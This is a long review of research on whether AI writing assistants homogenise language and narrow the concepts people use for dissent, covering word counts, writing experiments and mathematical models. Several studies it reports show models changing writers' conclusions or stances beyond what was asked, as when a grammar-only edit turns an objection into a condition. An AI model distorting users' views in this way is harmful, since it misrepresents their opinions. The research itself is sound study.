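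The difference makes sense if models edit many papers but few conversations. A model that edits a sentence replaces one word with another, such as "shows" with "underscores". Rudnicka says that ChatGPT and the writing program Grammarly both delete "in order to" and avoid slang and contractions. A speaker can start using a new word without dropping an old one. If this is right, software caused most of the declines in papers, and people still have the words in their vocabulary.

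However, a small decline in the use of alternatives would be very hard to detect in speech. If every additional "delve" in the Florida recordings replaced an "explore", then "explore" would have lost only about 2% of its uses, because "delve" gained 1.4 uses per million words and "explore" started at 69. Yakura and colleagues also counted how many episodes contained a word at least once, not how often people said it. A word like "good" comes up in almost any long conversation, so people could say it considerably less without changing that count. No large loss of alternatives has shown up in speech, but a slow one might have escaped notice.

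A decline would matter most for words that carry a criticism, but these are largely missing from the evidence. Researchers compiled most of their lists from words that a model overused or that had suddenly become popular. Mahadevan, an experienced journalist, told the Reuters Institute that the default style of AI writing tends to smooth out dialects, activist language and the ways that particular communities talk. Word counts could test this impression. Researchers could have a model edit complaints from before 2022, calculate scores for "exploitation", "surveillance" and "wage theft", and then check whether the words that the model removes have become rarer in podcasts about work.

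### Spread and convergence

Han's account, which builds on the linguist Salikoko Mufwene's work, helps explain why the second link can hold while the third fails. Mufwene thinks of a language as a pool of competing words and constructions. Each speaker meets only part of the pool, through the people she talks to, and builds her own version of the language from it. Han argues that a language model changes how often people encounter each option, but people still choose whether to reuse, reinterpret or reject it.

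Han separates the spread of a favoured word from convergence in people's choices, which is close to the difference between uptake and narrowing. Spread can even make language more varied. For example, if 90% of speakers say "explore" and 10% say "delve", and a model raises "delve" to 20%, the two words are used more evenly. The effective number of words in use, calculated with the formula that Wright and colleagues applied to claims, rises from about 1.4 to 1.6. If the model had instead raised "explore" to 99%, the number would have fallen to about 1.1. People rarely said many of the words that models overuse, so the spread of those words may well have added variety, at least at first.

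Han proposes testing whether people who read many of a model's answers come to differ less from one another, as they should if those answers are less varied than people's. If the favoured words become more common but people differ as much as before, the model has spread words without making people more alike. So far the evidence looks more like this outcome. Word variety in scientific papers did not break from its earlier trend, and Juzek says his results do not imply that languages are becoming more similar overall.

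Apparent convergence can also come from the way researchers measure it. In earlier work, Liu found that answers on technical websites seemed to grow more alike after ChatGPT appeared. This was only because the answers had become longer, and longer texts tended to score as more similar.

Han warns that even if researchers found that people's language had converged, they could not conclude that people's thoughts had. They would need separate measures of how people organise concepts, make judgements, remember or reason. Two managers may write "performance monitoring" in a report because the software suggested it, even though one thinks the scanners are harmless and the other thinks they are a form of spying. Klemperer caught himself using the Nazis' word "organise" even though he despised the regime.

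## Experiments on writing with AI assistance

Unlike word counts, experiments can separate a writer's own choices from a model's influence, because researchers control who gets AI help and know what people write without it.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine revisions of the same essays. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote opinion pieces for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the comments to three models: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku. They asked for a general improvement in some prompts, a completed or longer essay in others, and only minimal edits or corrected grammar in the rest.

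To measure changes in meaning, the researchers used embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a program calculates so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They reduced each list to two coordinates and drew an arrow from each first draft to its revision. The arrows for the students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions. The arrows for the models' revisions were longer and mostly parallel, and they ended in an area with no human essays. The shift was large even when the models were asked for minimal edits. But embeddings also respond to style, so part of the shift may reflect a more formal tone rather than different claims.

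Abdulhai and colleagues also measured how much of the vocabulary each revision replaced, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ ÷ mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ ÷ mᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of word i in the first draft and the revision, and mᵢ is the average of the two. The result is 0 if both drafts use the same words in the same proportions, and it rises as they have less in common. The table shows this and other changes from the first draft when the models made general improvements.

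| Measure | Students' own revisions | Models' revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence in words | Mostly 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.48 on average for Claude Haiku, often above 0.7 for GPT-5 mini |
| Pronouns | Typically changed by less than 5% | 40 to 60% fewer |
| Adjectives | Typically changed by less than 5% | 57 to 90% more |
| Positive words | Typically changed by less than 5% | 37 to 54% more |
| Negative words | Typically changed by less than 5% | 24 to 38% more |

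The models increased both positive and negative words, so they did not simply make the essays more cheerful. The loss of pronouns matters more for dissent, because the models also argued less from personal experience than people did, and more from statistics and logic. A complaint like Dana's about timed toilet breaks starts from what happened to her, and she may have no statistics to offer.

Some edits changed what an essay concluded. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages", which turned the objection into a condition for going ahead. Another student supported the cars but listed several arguments against them, including lost business for other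 industries and situations in which a car can't make a decision. GPT-5 mini reduced these to saying that the technology was imperfect and would need development and regulation. An omission like this could remove "function creep" from Dana's letter. Abdulhai and colleagues say that models often changed a writer's conclusion, but they support this with examples, which do not show how often it happened.

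Comparing the models with the students probably makes the models look worse than a fairer comparison would, because the students were revising their own work and knew what they meant. A professional editor who had never met them might also have changed a good deal. The students never saw the models' versions, so the comparison can't show whether they would have accepted the edits or whether the edits would have affected their later writing.

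### Wording and the writer's voice

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* found that content mostly survived editing. Its researchers took 1,000 texts from Reddit and 1,000 from computer science papers, all published before ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Google's Gemini Pro polish them. They scored the similarity between the embeddings a and b of each original and its polished version as

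a·b ÷ (|a| × |b|),

which is 1 when the two point in exactly the same direction. This is called cosine similarity. It was above 0.95 for 87% of the polished texts. Style was less stable. The variance in the texts' linguistic complexity, which shows how much they differ from one another, typically fell by 21 to 50%. There was an exception when Llama corrected the grammar of scientific texts, where variance rose by about 23%, possibly by chance.

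The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models' changes with those that people made, while *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* measured how close a polished text stayed to its original. A model can change much more than a student would and still keep most of the content. A high similarity score for a whole text also doesn't rule out an important change. For example, the clause Claude Haiku added about efficiency would barely affect the score of a long essay. The earlier study also used older models and gave them no expert comments.

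The researchers then tested how much a text still reveals about its writer. They trained programs to infer traits such as age, gender, personality and party from people's own writing, then applied them to the polished versions. The average accuracy score, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell by about 0.06. The score for age group fell from 0.35 to 0.26, where random guessing would score 0.24. With polished texts, the programs also more often mistook younger writers for older ones, women for men and Republicans for Democrats.

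An employee who reports her company anonymously might welcome this, because she is safer if her style doesn't identify her. But when letters of complaint are meant to show that many kinds of people share a grievance, AI polishing may make the letters look like copies of a single letter.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* looked for the same change in published writing. Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts all varied less in complexity after ChatGPT's release. The abstracts had already been growing more alike, as Bekkerman and colleagues also found for computer science papers. In local news, the estimated share of machine-written articles did not predict later declines in variation. The estimated share did predict them for Reddit stories, but only in a calculation that allowed for 20 months of delayed effects and had just 83 months of data. The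 evidence that models caused the decline is therefore weak.

### Cultural detail

An assistant can also change which details a writer includes. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Each participant wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, then wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. While typing, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, randomly assigned, saw suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They could press a key to accept a suggestion or keep typing. The other participants wrote without suggestions.

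The average cosine similarity between texts by an Indian and an American on the same topic was 0.48 when neither writer had AI suggestions and 0.54 when both did. Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted writers from one country with unassisted writers from the other to see which group's writing had shifted. Suggestions moved the Indians' texts towards the Americans' usual style more than the reverse, though both effects were small.

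A program that guessed whether a writer was Indian or American was right 90.6% of the time for texts written without AI suggestions and 83.5% for texts written with them. For emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. An email asking for leave rarely mentions a festival or national dish, so the suggestions seem to have changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about. Better grammar can't fully explain why the two groups' writing became more alike, because the suggestions did not reduce errors more for Indians than for Americans.

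The changes in content are easiest to see in the essays on festivals. An Indian participant writing about Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, cows and earthen lamps. Another, who had AI suggestions, wrote about sweets, presents, family gatherings and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". An unassisted essay on biryani described the Malabar style, with nutmeg, lemon pickle and date chutney, while an assisted one praised its "rich flavors and spices". Different people wrote the essays in each pair, and Agarwal and colleagues picked the pairs to illustrate a pattern. They say firecrackers were among the details missing from assisted essays, but their assisted Diwali example mentions lighting lamps and bursting fireworks.

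The suggestions may also have affected what people chose to write about. The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi. No Indian participant who wrote without suggestions chose sushi, but three who had suggestions did. But no Indian participant's essay included the first celebrity the model suggested. Participants kept typing until the model suggested the person they wanted or they had finished the name themselves.

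This supports Mollema's worry about default answers better than his own four questions did, because the participants came from the culture whose details were missing. Counting distinct words would again have missed the change, because the share of distinct words in the Indians' texts rose with suggestions until it matched the Americans', even as the texts became more alike. But leaving Laxmi out of an essay of at least 50 words doesn't mean a person has forgotten her. Agarwal and colleagues did not ask participants to write again without suggestions, so their experiment can't show whether even the habit of omission would last.

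### Stance

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave a random 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Twelve of the 55 refused to let it write any of their essay. The researchers classed 28, including those twelve, as light users and the other 27 as heavy users. They then used GPT-4o to classify each essay's stance. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the group without a model.

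That figure is less reliable than it looks. Participants were randomly given access to a model but chose how much to use it, and people with no firm view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let it answer for them. A fairer comparison would include all 55. If the light users were neutral as often as the people without a model, the increase among everyone with access would be about 34%. A model also judged which answers were neutral, and it might have mistaken a balanced tone for a neutral position.

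People who used an AI model heavily rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without one did, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays.

A far larger study, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), found almost the opposite change in stance. In it, 1,501 British adults each considered three political propositions from a pool of 100. They rated their agreement with each from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and participants edited it until it reflected their opinion. Another 10,017 people read the paragraphs without knowing which were AI-assisted and judged what the writers were like.

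When readers saw the assisted paragraphs, they rated the writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales. They also thought the writers were friendlier and more hopeful, and saw slightly less anger and disgust. The effects were smaller but didn't disappear when the model had the writer's full paragraph to work from.

The results probably differ because Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's opinion, whereas participants in the smaller trial could give it only the question. A model may argue forcefully when it is given an opinion and hedge when it isn't. If so, Dana's assistant might make her sound surer that the scanners are wrong but less angry about them, while a colleague who asked only for "something about the scanners" might get a balanced discussion.

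Assistance can also strengthen a dissenter's position. Readers were much more likely to think that assisted writers were well educated and native English speakers. Assistance also made writers seem more confident, by about 18 points for those who had seemed least confident on their own and by fewer than three for those who already seemed confident. Readers often give people too little credibility because of how they write, and a polished complaint might avoid that prejudice. In further tests, readers trusted assisted writers more when the model had distorted their views more, so some of this credibility goes to opinions the writers don't quite hold.

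Writers did little to prevent this distortion. They edited only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly slightly, and preferred the assisted version to their own 63% of the time. Yet on average they said they would not want a model to make their politics seem more extreme. Röttger and colleagues tried three remedies. Warning writers about such distortions changed neither how often they edited nor which version they preferred. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance did not reliably help. Finally, they trained a program to score several candidate paragraphs and pick a less distorting one. This reduced the distortion, but writers accepted the result less often.

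None of this shows whether the writers' reasons made it into the finished paragraphs. Researchers could check by comparing the paragraphs with the reasons participants listed before the model wrote anything, and counting the criticisms that were left out.

### Changes in the writer's own opinion

Other researchers have asked whether an assistant changes its user's beliefs as well as the text. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant set to argue for one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it. In a survey afterwards, they were also more likely to say they held its opinion.

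A bias towards pleasantness could also affect complaints. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a paper on gender bias in predictive text, describes earlier experiments in which people wrote more favourable reviews when the suggested words leaned positive and harsher ones when they leaned negative. It also cites evidence that longer suggestions have more influence on the opinions people express.

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues extended this work to questions such as the death penalty and votes for people convicted of felonies. In two experiments with 2,582 people, a survey after the writing task showed that those who used a biased assistant had moved towards its position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about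 half a point on a five-point scale. Most users thought the suggestions were reasonable and did not notice the bias or the change in their own views.

Warnings did not help here either. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, people's views shifted whether the researchers warned them about the bias before or after they wrote. Suggestions also had a stronger effect than showing people the same side's arguments. The researchers think people persuade themselves by writing the biased view. That explanation needs qualifying, because Particle.news reports that views shifted even among people who didn't accept the suggested text. They may have written something similar in their own words, or reading the suggestions may have been enough.

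Researchers told the assistants in these experiments to argue for a side. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction, so its effect on opinion might be smaller and would be harder to predict. The surveys have an advantage over the studies of texts because people answered for themselves after they finished writing. But they answered soon afterwards, and a survey that names the death penalty and offers a scale does not test whether someone could think of an objection to it. A person who comes to support the death penalty can still understand why others call it cruel. Her change of mind would weaken dissent through ordinary persuasion, without removing the concept she would need to object.

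### The range of ideas across writers

A model can help each writer while making the group's writing less varied. The best-known evidence is Doshi and Hauser's (2024) short-story experiment, which Abdulhai and colleagues cite. Readers rated stories as more creative when the writers had received ideas from a model, but those stories were more alike than the ones people wrote alone. In 2025, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reported that ChatGPT also reduces the diversity of ideas in brainstorming. If every writer gains from using the model, nobody has a personal reason to stop, and writers who see only their own story can't tell that it resembles the others.

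Criticism may narrow in the same way. Abdulhai and colleagues compared two reviews of each of about 9,000 papers submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference, one that a detection program attributed entirely to a person and one that it attributed entirely to a model. They had GPT-4o list the strengths and weaknesses that each review identified. People were 58% more likely than models to criticise a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to discuss its relevance, while models were 136% more likely to bring up whether others could reproduce the work.

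Unlike an essay about a favourite food, a review is meant to find fault, so this is the closest the evidence comes to showing a change in criticism at work. The machine-written reviews criticised different things, though they did not criticise less in every respect. Their average score was higher, at 4.43 against 4.13, though the paper's abstract gives the difference as a full point. Reviewers who have a model write their reviews may have differed from the others to begin with, and detection programs make mistakes. Scientists surely still have the concept of an unclear paper, but if models write enough reviews, authors will be told less often that their papers are unclear. This is the fourth position, in which people know a concept but rarely use it.

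AI assistance does not always make a group's writing less varied. In the trial on money and happiness, light users' essays varied about as much as those of people without a model. The light users had mostly used the model to find information or get comments, and wrote the essays themselves. This fits the suggestion that people should form their own ideas first, although people who like to write may both use the model less and write more varied essays. Expert comments also made the models' revisions of the students' essays less uniform.

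Using several models may help less than hoped. GPT-5 mini, Gemini and Claude Haiku all moved the students' essays in the same direction. In the British study, no two models significantly changed readers' impressions in opposite directions. So giving each writer a different one of these models would have left much of the common shift in place.

Varied instructions are more promising, but the evidence comes mainly from models working without human writers. Sourati and colleagues describe systems in which several models play people with contrasting political views, which can produce a wider range of meanings and words. It is unclear whether that range matches the opinions of real people. To test this approach with writers, researchers could give each person an assistant with different instructions, then compare the group's finished texts with those of a group whose assistants all had the same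 instructions.

### After the assistant is gone

People who write similar texts with AI could still have ideas as varied as ever. Only their unaided work can show whether their own ideas have narrowed, and few experiments have measured it. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) reports one with 61 college students. Some used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days, while the others worked alone. On the seventh and thirtieth days, everyone worked without it. The ChatGPT group was more creative while using the program but lost this advantage without it. Their ideas also grew more alike, and stayed so after they stopped using it.

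*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) found something similar in a task where people had to produce many different ideas. Participants who received strategies from a language model had less varied ideas while they used the strategies and afterwards. A strategy from a human teacher might well have had the same effect, since people who learn one method tend to keep using it.

These are the best signs that the effects of AI assistance can last after people stop using it. They go further than the experiment by Yakura and colleagues, in which people kept using a chatbot's synonyms for a few minutes, but they are still weak evidence for the fourth link, that concepts become less available. With 61 students in two groups, a few people with similar habits could noticeably affect the result. More importantly, people who produce similar ideas may still be able to remember others if given a hint.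 The experiments didn't test whether participants could recognise or explain the ideas that had stopped appearing.

A study from outside writing research comes closer to the right design. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which people classified images in a simulated medical diagnosis task, with advice from a supposed AI system that made systematic errors. When the researchers removed the advice, people repeated those errors on their own. The researchers knew in advance which errors to look for, so they could tell what people had absorbed from the advice.

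None of the writing experiments described here measured which criticisms people could name or argue for unaided afterwards. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning employees to write several workplace complaints alone, with an ordinary assistant, or with one that consistently leaves out a particular concept, such as function creep. A week and a month later, the employees would explain without help what was wrong in new cases. Judges who did not know which group each employee was in would count how many named the concept, described it in other words, or recognised it only when somebody mentioned it.

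## Mathematical models of shrinking vocabulary

The longest of these experiments followed people for about a month, but a society might take decades to lose a concept. A mathematical model can cover decades because researchers assume a rule for how people's language responds to what they read, instead of observing them. From that rule, they calculate the conditions under which a word or sense would become rare, disappear or recover. Only data can show whether people follow the rule.

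### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for easy arithmetic and come from no published study. Suppose that "privacy" has the sense Dana intended, not being watched, in 10% of its uses at work, and means data security in the rest. AI assistants write 30% of what people read and use Dana's sense 2% of the time. People then use each sense as often as they read it. If p is the share of uses with Dana's sense, m is the fraction of reading that comes from assistants and q is the share in the assistants' text, the share in the next period is

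(1 − m)p + mq.

The share for Dana's sense falls from 10% to 7.6%, 5.9%, 4.7%, 3.9% and 3.3% over five periods. Each period closes 30% of the remaining gap between people and the assistants, so the share approaches 2% and never goes below it. The formula doesn't specify the length of a period, which could be a year or a generation.

If the assistants never use Dana's sense, its share falls to 1.7% after five periods and 0.3% after ten, and it keeps falling toward zero.

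The model can also include a separate community, such as union organisers, who make up 5% of speakers and use Dana's sense 60% of the time whatever they read. If they write as much as other people do, they alone keep the sense at 3% of all uses (5% × 60%), even after everyone else has dropped it. If 1% of what everyone else reads comes from the organisers, other people's use of the sense settles at about 1.9%, although the assistants still never use it.

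Retraining can remove the 2% floor. Suppose developers keep retraining the assistants on recent text, and after each update the assistants use Dana's sense a fifth as often as people do at that point. In the first period, the share still falls from 10% to 7.6%. But the assistants' use now falls along with people's, so the share shrinks by 24% in every period and tends to zero.

### Shared and personalised assistants

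Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, analyse a fuller version of this process. They represent a writer's style as a list of shares, one for each linguistic feature, such as a word or a type of sentence. If pᵢ is the style of writer i and q is the assistant's style, then after each round of use

new pᵢ = (1 − αᵢ)pᵢ + αᵢ[(1 − λᵢ)rᵢ + λᵢq].

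Here αᵢ is how quickly the writer adapts, rᵢ is the style she would prefer, and λᵢ is how far she conforms to the assistant. The preferred style is the main difference from the worked example, in which people only copied. The writer ends up with her preferred style if λᵢ is 0, the assistant's style if it is 1, and a mixture if it is in between.

The assistant may change too:

new q = βq + (1 − β) × (average of all writers' new styles),

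where β is how much of its old style it keeps. If β is 1, the assistant is fixed. A personalised assistant has its own q for each user, and replaces the average with a blend in which a fraction ρ comes from that user's writing and the rest from everyone's.

The table applies these formulas to the invented example. The organisers prefer to use Dana's sense 60% of the time, and everyone else prefers never to use it. Everyone gives equal weight to the assistant and to their own preference, so λ is 0.5. At the start, the assistant never uses the sense.

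| Assistant | Organisers' use in the long run | Everyone else's use | Share of all uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared and fixed | 30% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Shared, updated on everybody | 31.5% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Personalised, two-thirds from the user's own writing | 45.75% | 0.75% | 3% |
| Personalised, wholly from the user's own writing | 60% | 0% | 3% |

Updating a shared assistant on its users preserves the sense in this case, because the assistant eventually loses its original habits and reflects writers' average preferences. The organisers still become less distinctive, differing from everyone else by 30 percentage points whether the assistant is fixed or updated. Thejaswi and colleagues prove that this holds generally when everyone conforms to the same degree.

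This result is better than the one in the worked example, where updating drove the sense to zero. The results differ because Thejaswi and colleagues' assistant accurately copies its users' average, while the one in the worked example underuses the sense after every update. Post-training could plausibly cause such underuse, since it can make a model's answers more alike in meaning, but nobody has measured whether it suppresses the same sense from one version to the next.

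Personalisation widens the gap between writers by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − ρλ), which is 1.5 in the third row and 2 in the fourth. The last row is the most diverse but arguably the worst for the organisers, because nobody outside their group uses the sense and outsiders may not understand it, as in Goetze's ghettoization. A population can therefore have a high diversity score and still have a poor shared repertoire.

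Thejaswi and colleagues also simulated 100 writers with ten features and random preferences over 200 rounds. Diversity, measured as the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between pairs of writers, fell from about 0.175 to about 0.057 with a shared assistant updated on everybody, 0.095 with a partly personalised one and 0.171 with a fully personalised one. With a fixed shared assistant, it ended between the first two values. Fixed and updated assistants no longer gave the same diversity because some writers in these runs conformed much more than others.

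Diversity fell below its final level within about five rounds and then partly recovered. If real use followed this pattern, an estimate based on the sharp early drop would overstate the eventual loss.

Thejaswi and colleagues say that their parameters are not estimates of anything real, that their model leaves out colleagues, books and other influences on language, and that it tracks style rather than meaning. The model also assumes that each writer's preferred style never changes, which keeps diversity above zero. This assumption matters for dissent because a young employee can't prefer a sense of "privacy" that she has never come across. If people form their preferences from text that assistants have already influenced, those preferences would drift too, and the model doesn't account for this.

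### Why writers might conform too much

The same paper asks how much writers would choose to conform. Each writer gains b from writing in the standard way, because readers find it clear, loses c by giving up her preferred style, and gains θ from being distinguishable from others. When all writers are alike and b is more than twice θ, each chooses a conformity of

(b − θ) ÷ (b − θ + c),

while the level that would be best for the group is

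(b − 2θ) ÷ (b − 2θ + c).

With b = 3, θ = 1 and c = 1, writers conform by two-thirds, but conforming by half would be best and would leave 2.25 times as much diversity. Writers conform too much because each one's distinctive style also makes the others more distinctive, and she has no reason to count that benefit. Even a writer who refuses to conform is worse off when others conform.

This partly applies to Dana. A standard letter may get her a quicker reply, while dropping "function creep" partly harms colleagues, who will later have to explain the idea from scratch. But Dana wants to be understood rather than to be distinctive, and her manager is more likely to understand the term if many people use it. Thejaswi and colleagues show that when two writers depart from the standard in the same direction, one can gain if the other conforms, because she then stands out more. A dissenter would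 usually be worse off after losing an ally in this way.

### One source with many listeners

In the equations above, writers are connected only through an assistant. Yakura and colleagues simulated people who also talk to one another. Their network has 2,000 speakers, each linked to about six others. Most links are between neighbours, and a few are long-distance. Every speaker prefers one of two synonyms, and about 10% start out preferring the one the assistant will favour. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker adopts the preference of one of her contacts. In 0.5% of steps, she instead picks a word at random, with a 10% chance of picking the favoured one.

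After 100 rounds, the researchers added a hub that always used the favoured word. They linked it to 0.5%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the speakers and ran the simulation for another 300 rounds. For comparison, they made one ordinary speaker always use the word too, but with only the usual six contacts. The hub spread the word much further than that speaker did, including among speakers with no direct link to the hub.

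This follows from the settings. When the hub is linked to a tenth of the speakers, it is one of about seven contacts for each of them, so speakers copy it directly in about 1.4% of all steps, nearly three times as often as they pick a word afresh. Everyone who copies the hub can then pass the word on.

This simulation supports the idea that assistants can influence people who never use them, but it can't show a word dying out. Whenever a speaker picks afresh, she has a 90% chance of choosing the other synonym, so that word always comes back. The same rule applies to a hub that favours a threatened word, so a union newsletter or popular podcast that kept saying "function creep" could preserve the term among people who had never read or heard either.

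### When people stop adding to common knowledge

A society could lose concepts through copying, or because people stop doing the work that produces and maintains them. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, models the second possibility for knowledge in general.

They distinguish general knowledge, such as how diseases work, from knowledge of one's own circumstances, such as a patient's symptoms. People need both to make good decisions. Someone who works on her own problem also adds a little to the general knowledge everyone shares, but she gets almost none of the benefit of that addition. An AI assistant that gives accurate personal advice gives her less reason to make the effort. She may make better decisions today, but general knowledge grows more slowly.

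If X is how precise the community's general knowledge is, it changes according to

1 ÷ (new X) = 1 ÷ (X + kE) + d,

where E is everybody's combined effort, k is how much effort adds to shared knowledge, and d is how much knowledge goes out of date as the world changes. Effort rises with X, because personal details are more useful to somebody who understands the general subject. It falls as the assistant becomes more accurate.

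This can create two stable outcomes. In one, people know a lot and keep learning. In the other, general knowledge has dwindled to nothing, so effort is no longer worthwhile. A tipping point separates them, and a more accurate assistant makes the collapsed outcome easier to reach. Above a certain accuracy, the good outcome disappears.

The collapse depends on people cutting their effort sharply when its benefits fall. Acemoglu and colleagues set the cost of effort e at eᵅ ÷ α. The collapsed state is stable only if α is below 1.25, meaning the cost of each extra unit of effort rises slowly. For this reason, *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the result is conditional. Collapse is unlikely if professional standards, curiosity or institutional duties keep people learning.

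Recovery requires getting back above the tipping point. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary of the paper for policymakers, this would generally take a temporary moratorium on AI systems that give such advice, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. In the model, better ways of pooling what people learn also help. If AI systems can produce some useful general knowledge on their own, a little remains after the collapse.

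The closest parallel to dissent is the case of Carmita Wood, whose problem led her group to a concept that strangers could use. A woman in her position today might ask an assistant about her boss, get sensible advice on her claim and never meet other women with the same problem. The advice could help her but make the next such concept less likely to form.

But the collapse also requires knowledge to go out of date. If d is 0, X can never fall, however little effort people make. Medical knowledge goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear, but "function creep" still describes Dana's scanners. The loss of a concept like this would have to come from people forgetting it or newcomers never learning it, and the paper doesn't model either.

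### What the rules leave out

In most of these models, seeing a word more often never makes people use it less. The decline of "delve" shows that people sometimes avoid a word after seeing it too often. But avoidance protects the alternatives only if people recognise the assistant's wording. "Performance monitoring" sounds like a company policy, so Dana's manager would have no particular reason to avoid it.

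A different rule can make languages multiply. In *A Self-Organized Tower of Babel* (2025), agents benefit from sharing codes with partners and suffer from sharing them with rivals, and distinct groups emerge. Slang may partly work this way, as did some private vocabularies under dictatorship. But such codes are of limited use to Dana, because her complaint has to persuade an outsider.

People also reinvent concepts when they need them. If the assistants in the worked example again never use Dana's sense, but people arrive at it independently often enough to add 0.3 percentage points to its share each period, the share levels off at 1% instead of falling to zero. This can happen without the organisers, as long as there are always some employees who dislike being watched and look for a way to say so.

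Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* warns that language models tend to produce text near the centre of what they have learned, but it also notes that people, unlike models, can seek out rare knowledge when they think it worthwhile. How much they do so would have to be measured. Using several different models may also help. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) found in experiments that a varied set of language models maintained its performance better over repeated rounds of training than a single dominant model did.

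Models of language change can be tested against history. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) describes a model of two competing languages that, with suitable parameters, closely fits historical numbers of Scottish Gaelic, Welsh and Quechua speakers. The models of AI influence have no comparable record to fit. Even good data may miss the cases that matter here. *Statistical physics of language change inferred from time evolving maps* (2026) fitted a model to survey data but excluded the rare variants. This doesn't distort its account of how the common variants compete, but it doesn't examine what happens to the rare ones.

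### Rare, unused and lost

A sense of a word becomes rare whenever assistants use it less than people do and people partly copy the assistants. These conditions are easy to meet, and the resulting harm is the mildest kind, in which people understand a concept but seldom think of it.

Whether a rare sense of a word recovers depends on why people use the words they do. If everyone gave up AI assistants after the share of Dana's sense had fallen to 3.3%, the copying rule in the worked example would keep it at 3.3%, because people would then copy one another. The share would rise only if some source used the sense more often than people do. If people kept using assistants and developers changed them to use the sense 10% of the time, its share would climb to 5.3%, 6.7% and 7.7% over the next three periods. Under Thejaswi and colleagues' rule, people who stopped conforming would return to their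 preferred styles without help. An experiment could distinguish the two rules by following writers for long enough after they lose access to an assistant. The small study in which students' ideas stayed alike for a month fits the copying rule better, but a month may be too short for old habits to return.

A sense would disappear from active use only if assistants either avoided it almost completely or underused it again after every update, no committed community kept using it, and people hardly ever reinvented it. Disappearance is also more likely in a smaller society. If the assistants never use Dana's sense, its share after 20 periods is about 0.008%. Among 10,000 uses of "privacy", that averages less than one use of the sense, with a 45% chance of none in that period. Among 10 million uses, about 800 would remain. A small language community or a single profession could therefore lose a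 sense long before a whole country did, though its members might still understand it if they read it in an old letter.

Irrecoverable loss would require much more. Nobody could remember the sense, no readable record of it could survive, and nobody who needed it could work it out again. Some models assume permanence from the start. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, define lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. In their model, users learn from an assistant that learns from them, and they mistake their own returning opinions for independent evidence. If each user's belief has weight a for the assistant and the assistant's has weight b for each user, a group of n users settles permanently on a false belief when

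n × a × b > 1.

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. In the model, users never talk to one another, and the weights don't change when the belief turns out to be wrong. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and sources of AI ability that don't depend on people counteract this effect.

They also looked for signs of this loop in a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after some new versions appeared and stayed lower, though in some cases it rose over time. This is more relevant to the claim about dissent than a count of "delve", but it doesn't show which concepts people have lost. What people ask a chatbot about may change because the chatbot has improved or attracted different users.

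A belief can lock in permanently even if people keep the concepts needed to dispute it. For a concept to be lost for good, it would also have to disappear from libraries and language models. Successive models might lose rare material if developers trained them mostly on text from earlier models. Researchers had hoped that ordinary human writing would prevent this, but Yakura and colleagues point out that human language is no longer independent of AI. However, developers and everyone else can still keep text from before 2022.

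A surviving record helps only if someone consults it. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) observes that AI summaries and chatbots are becoming easier to use than alternatives such as libraries. A sense of a word could therefore go unused for a long time even though it remains in thousands of books.
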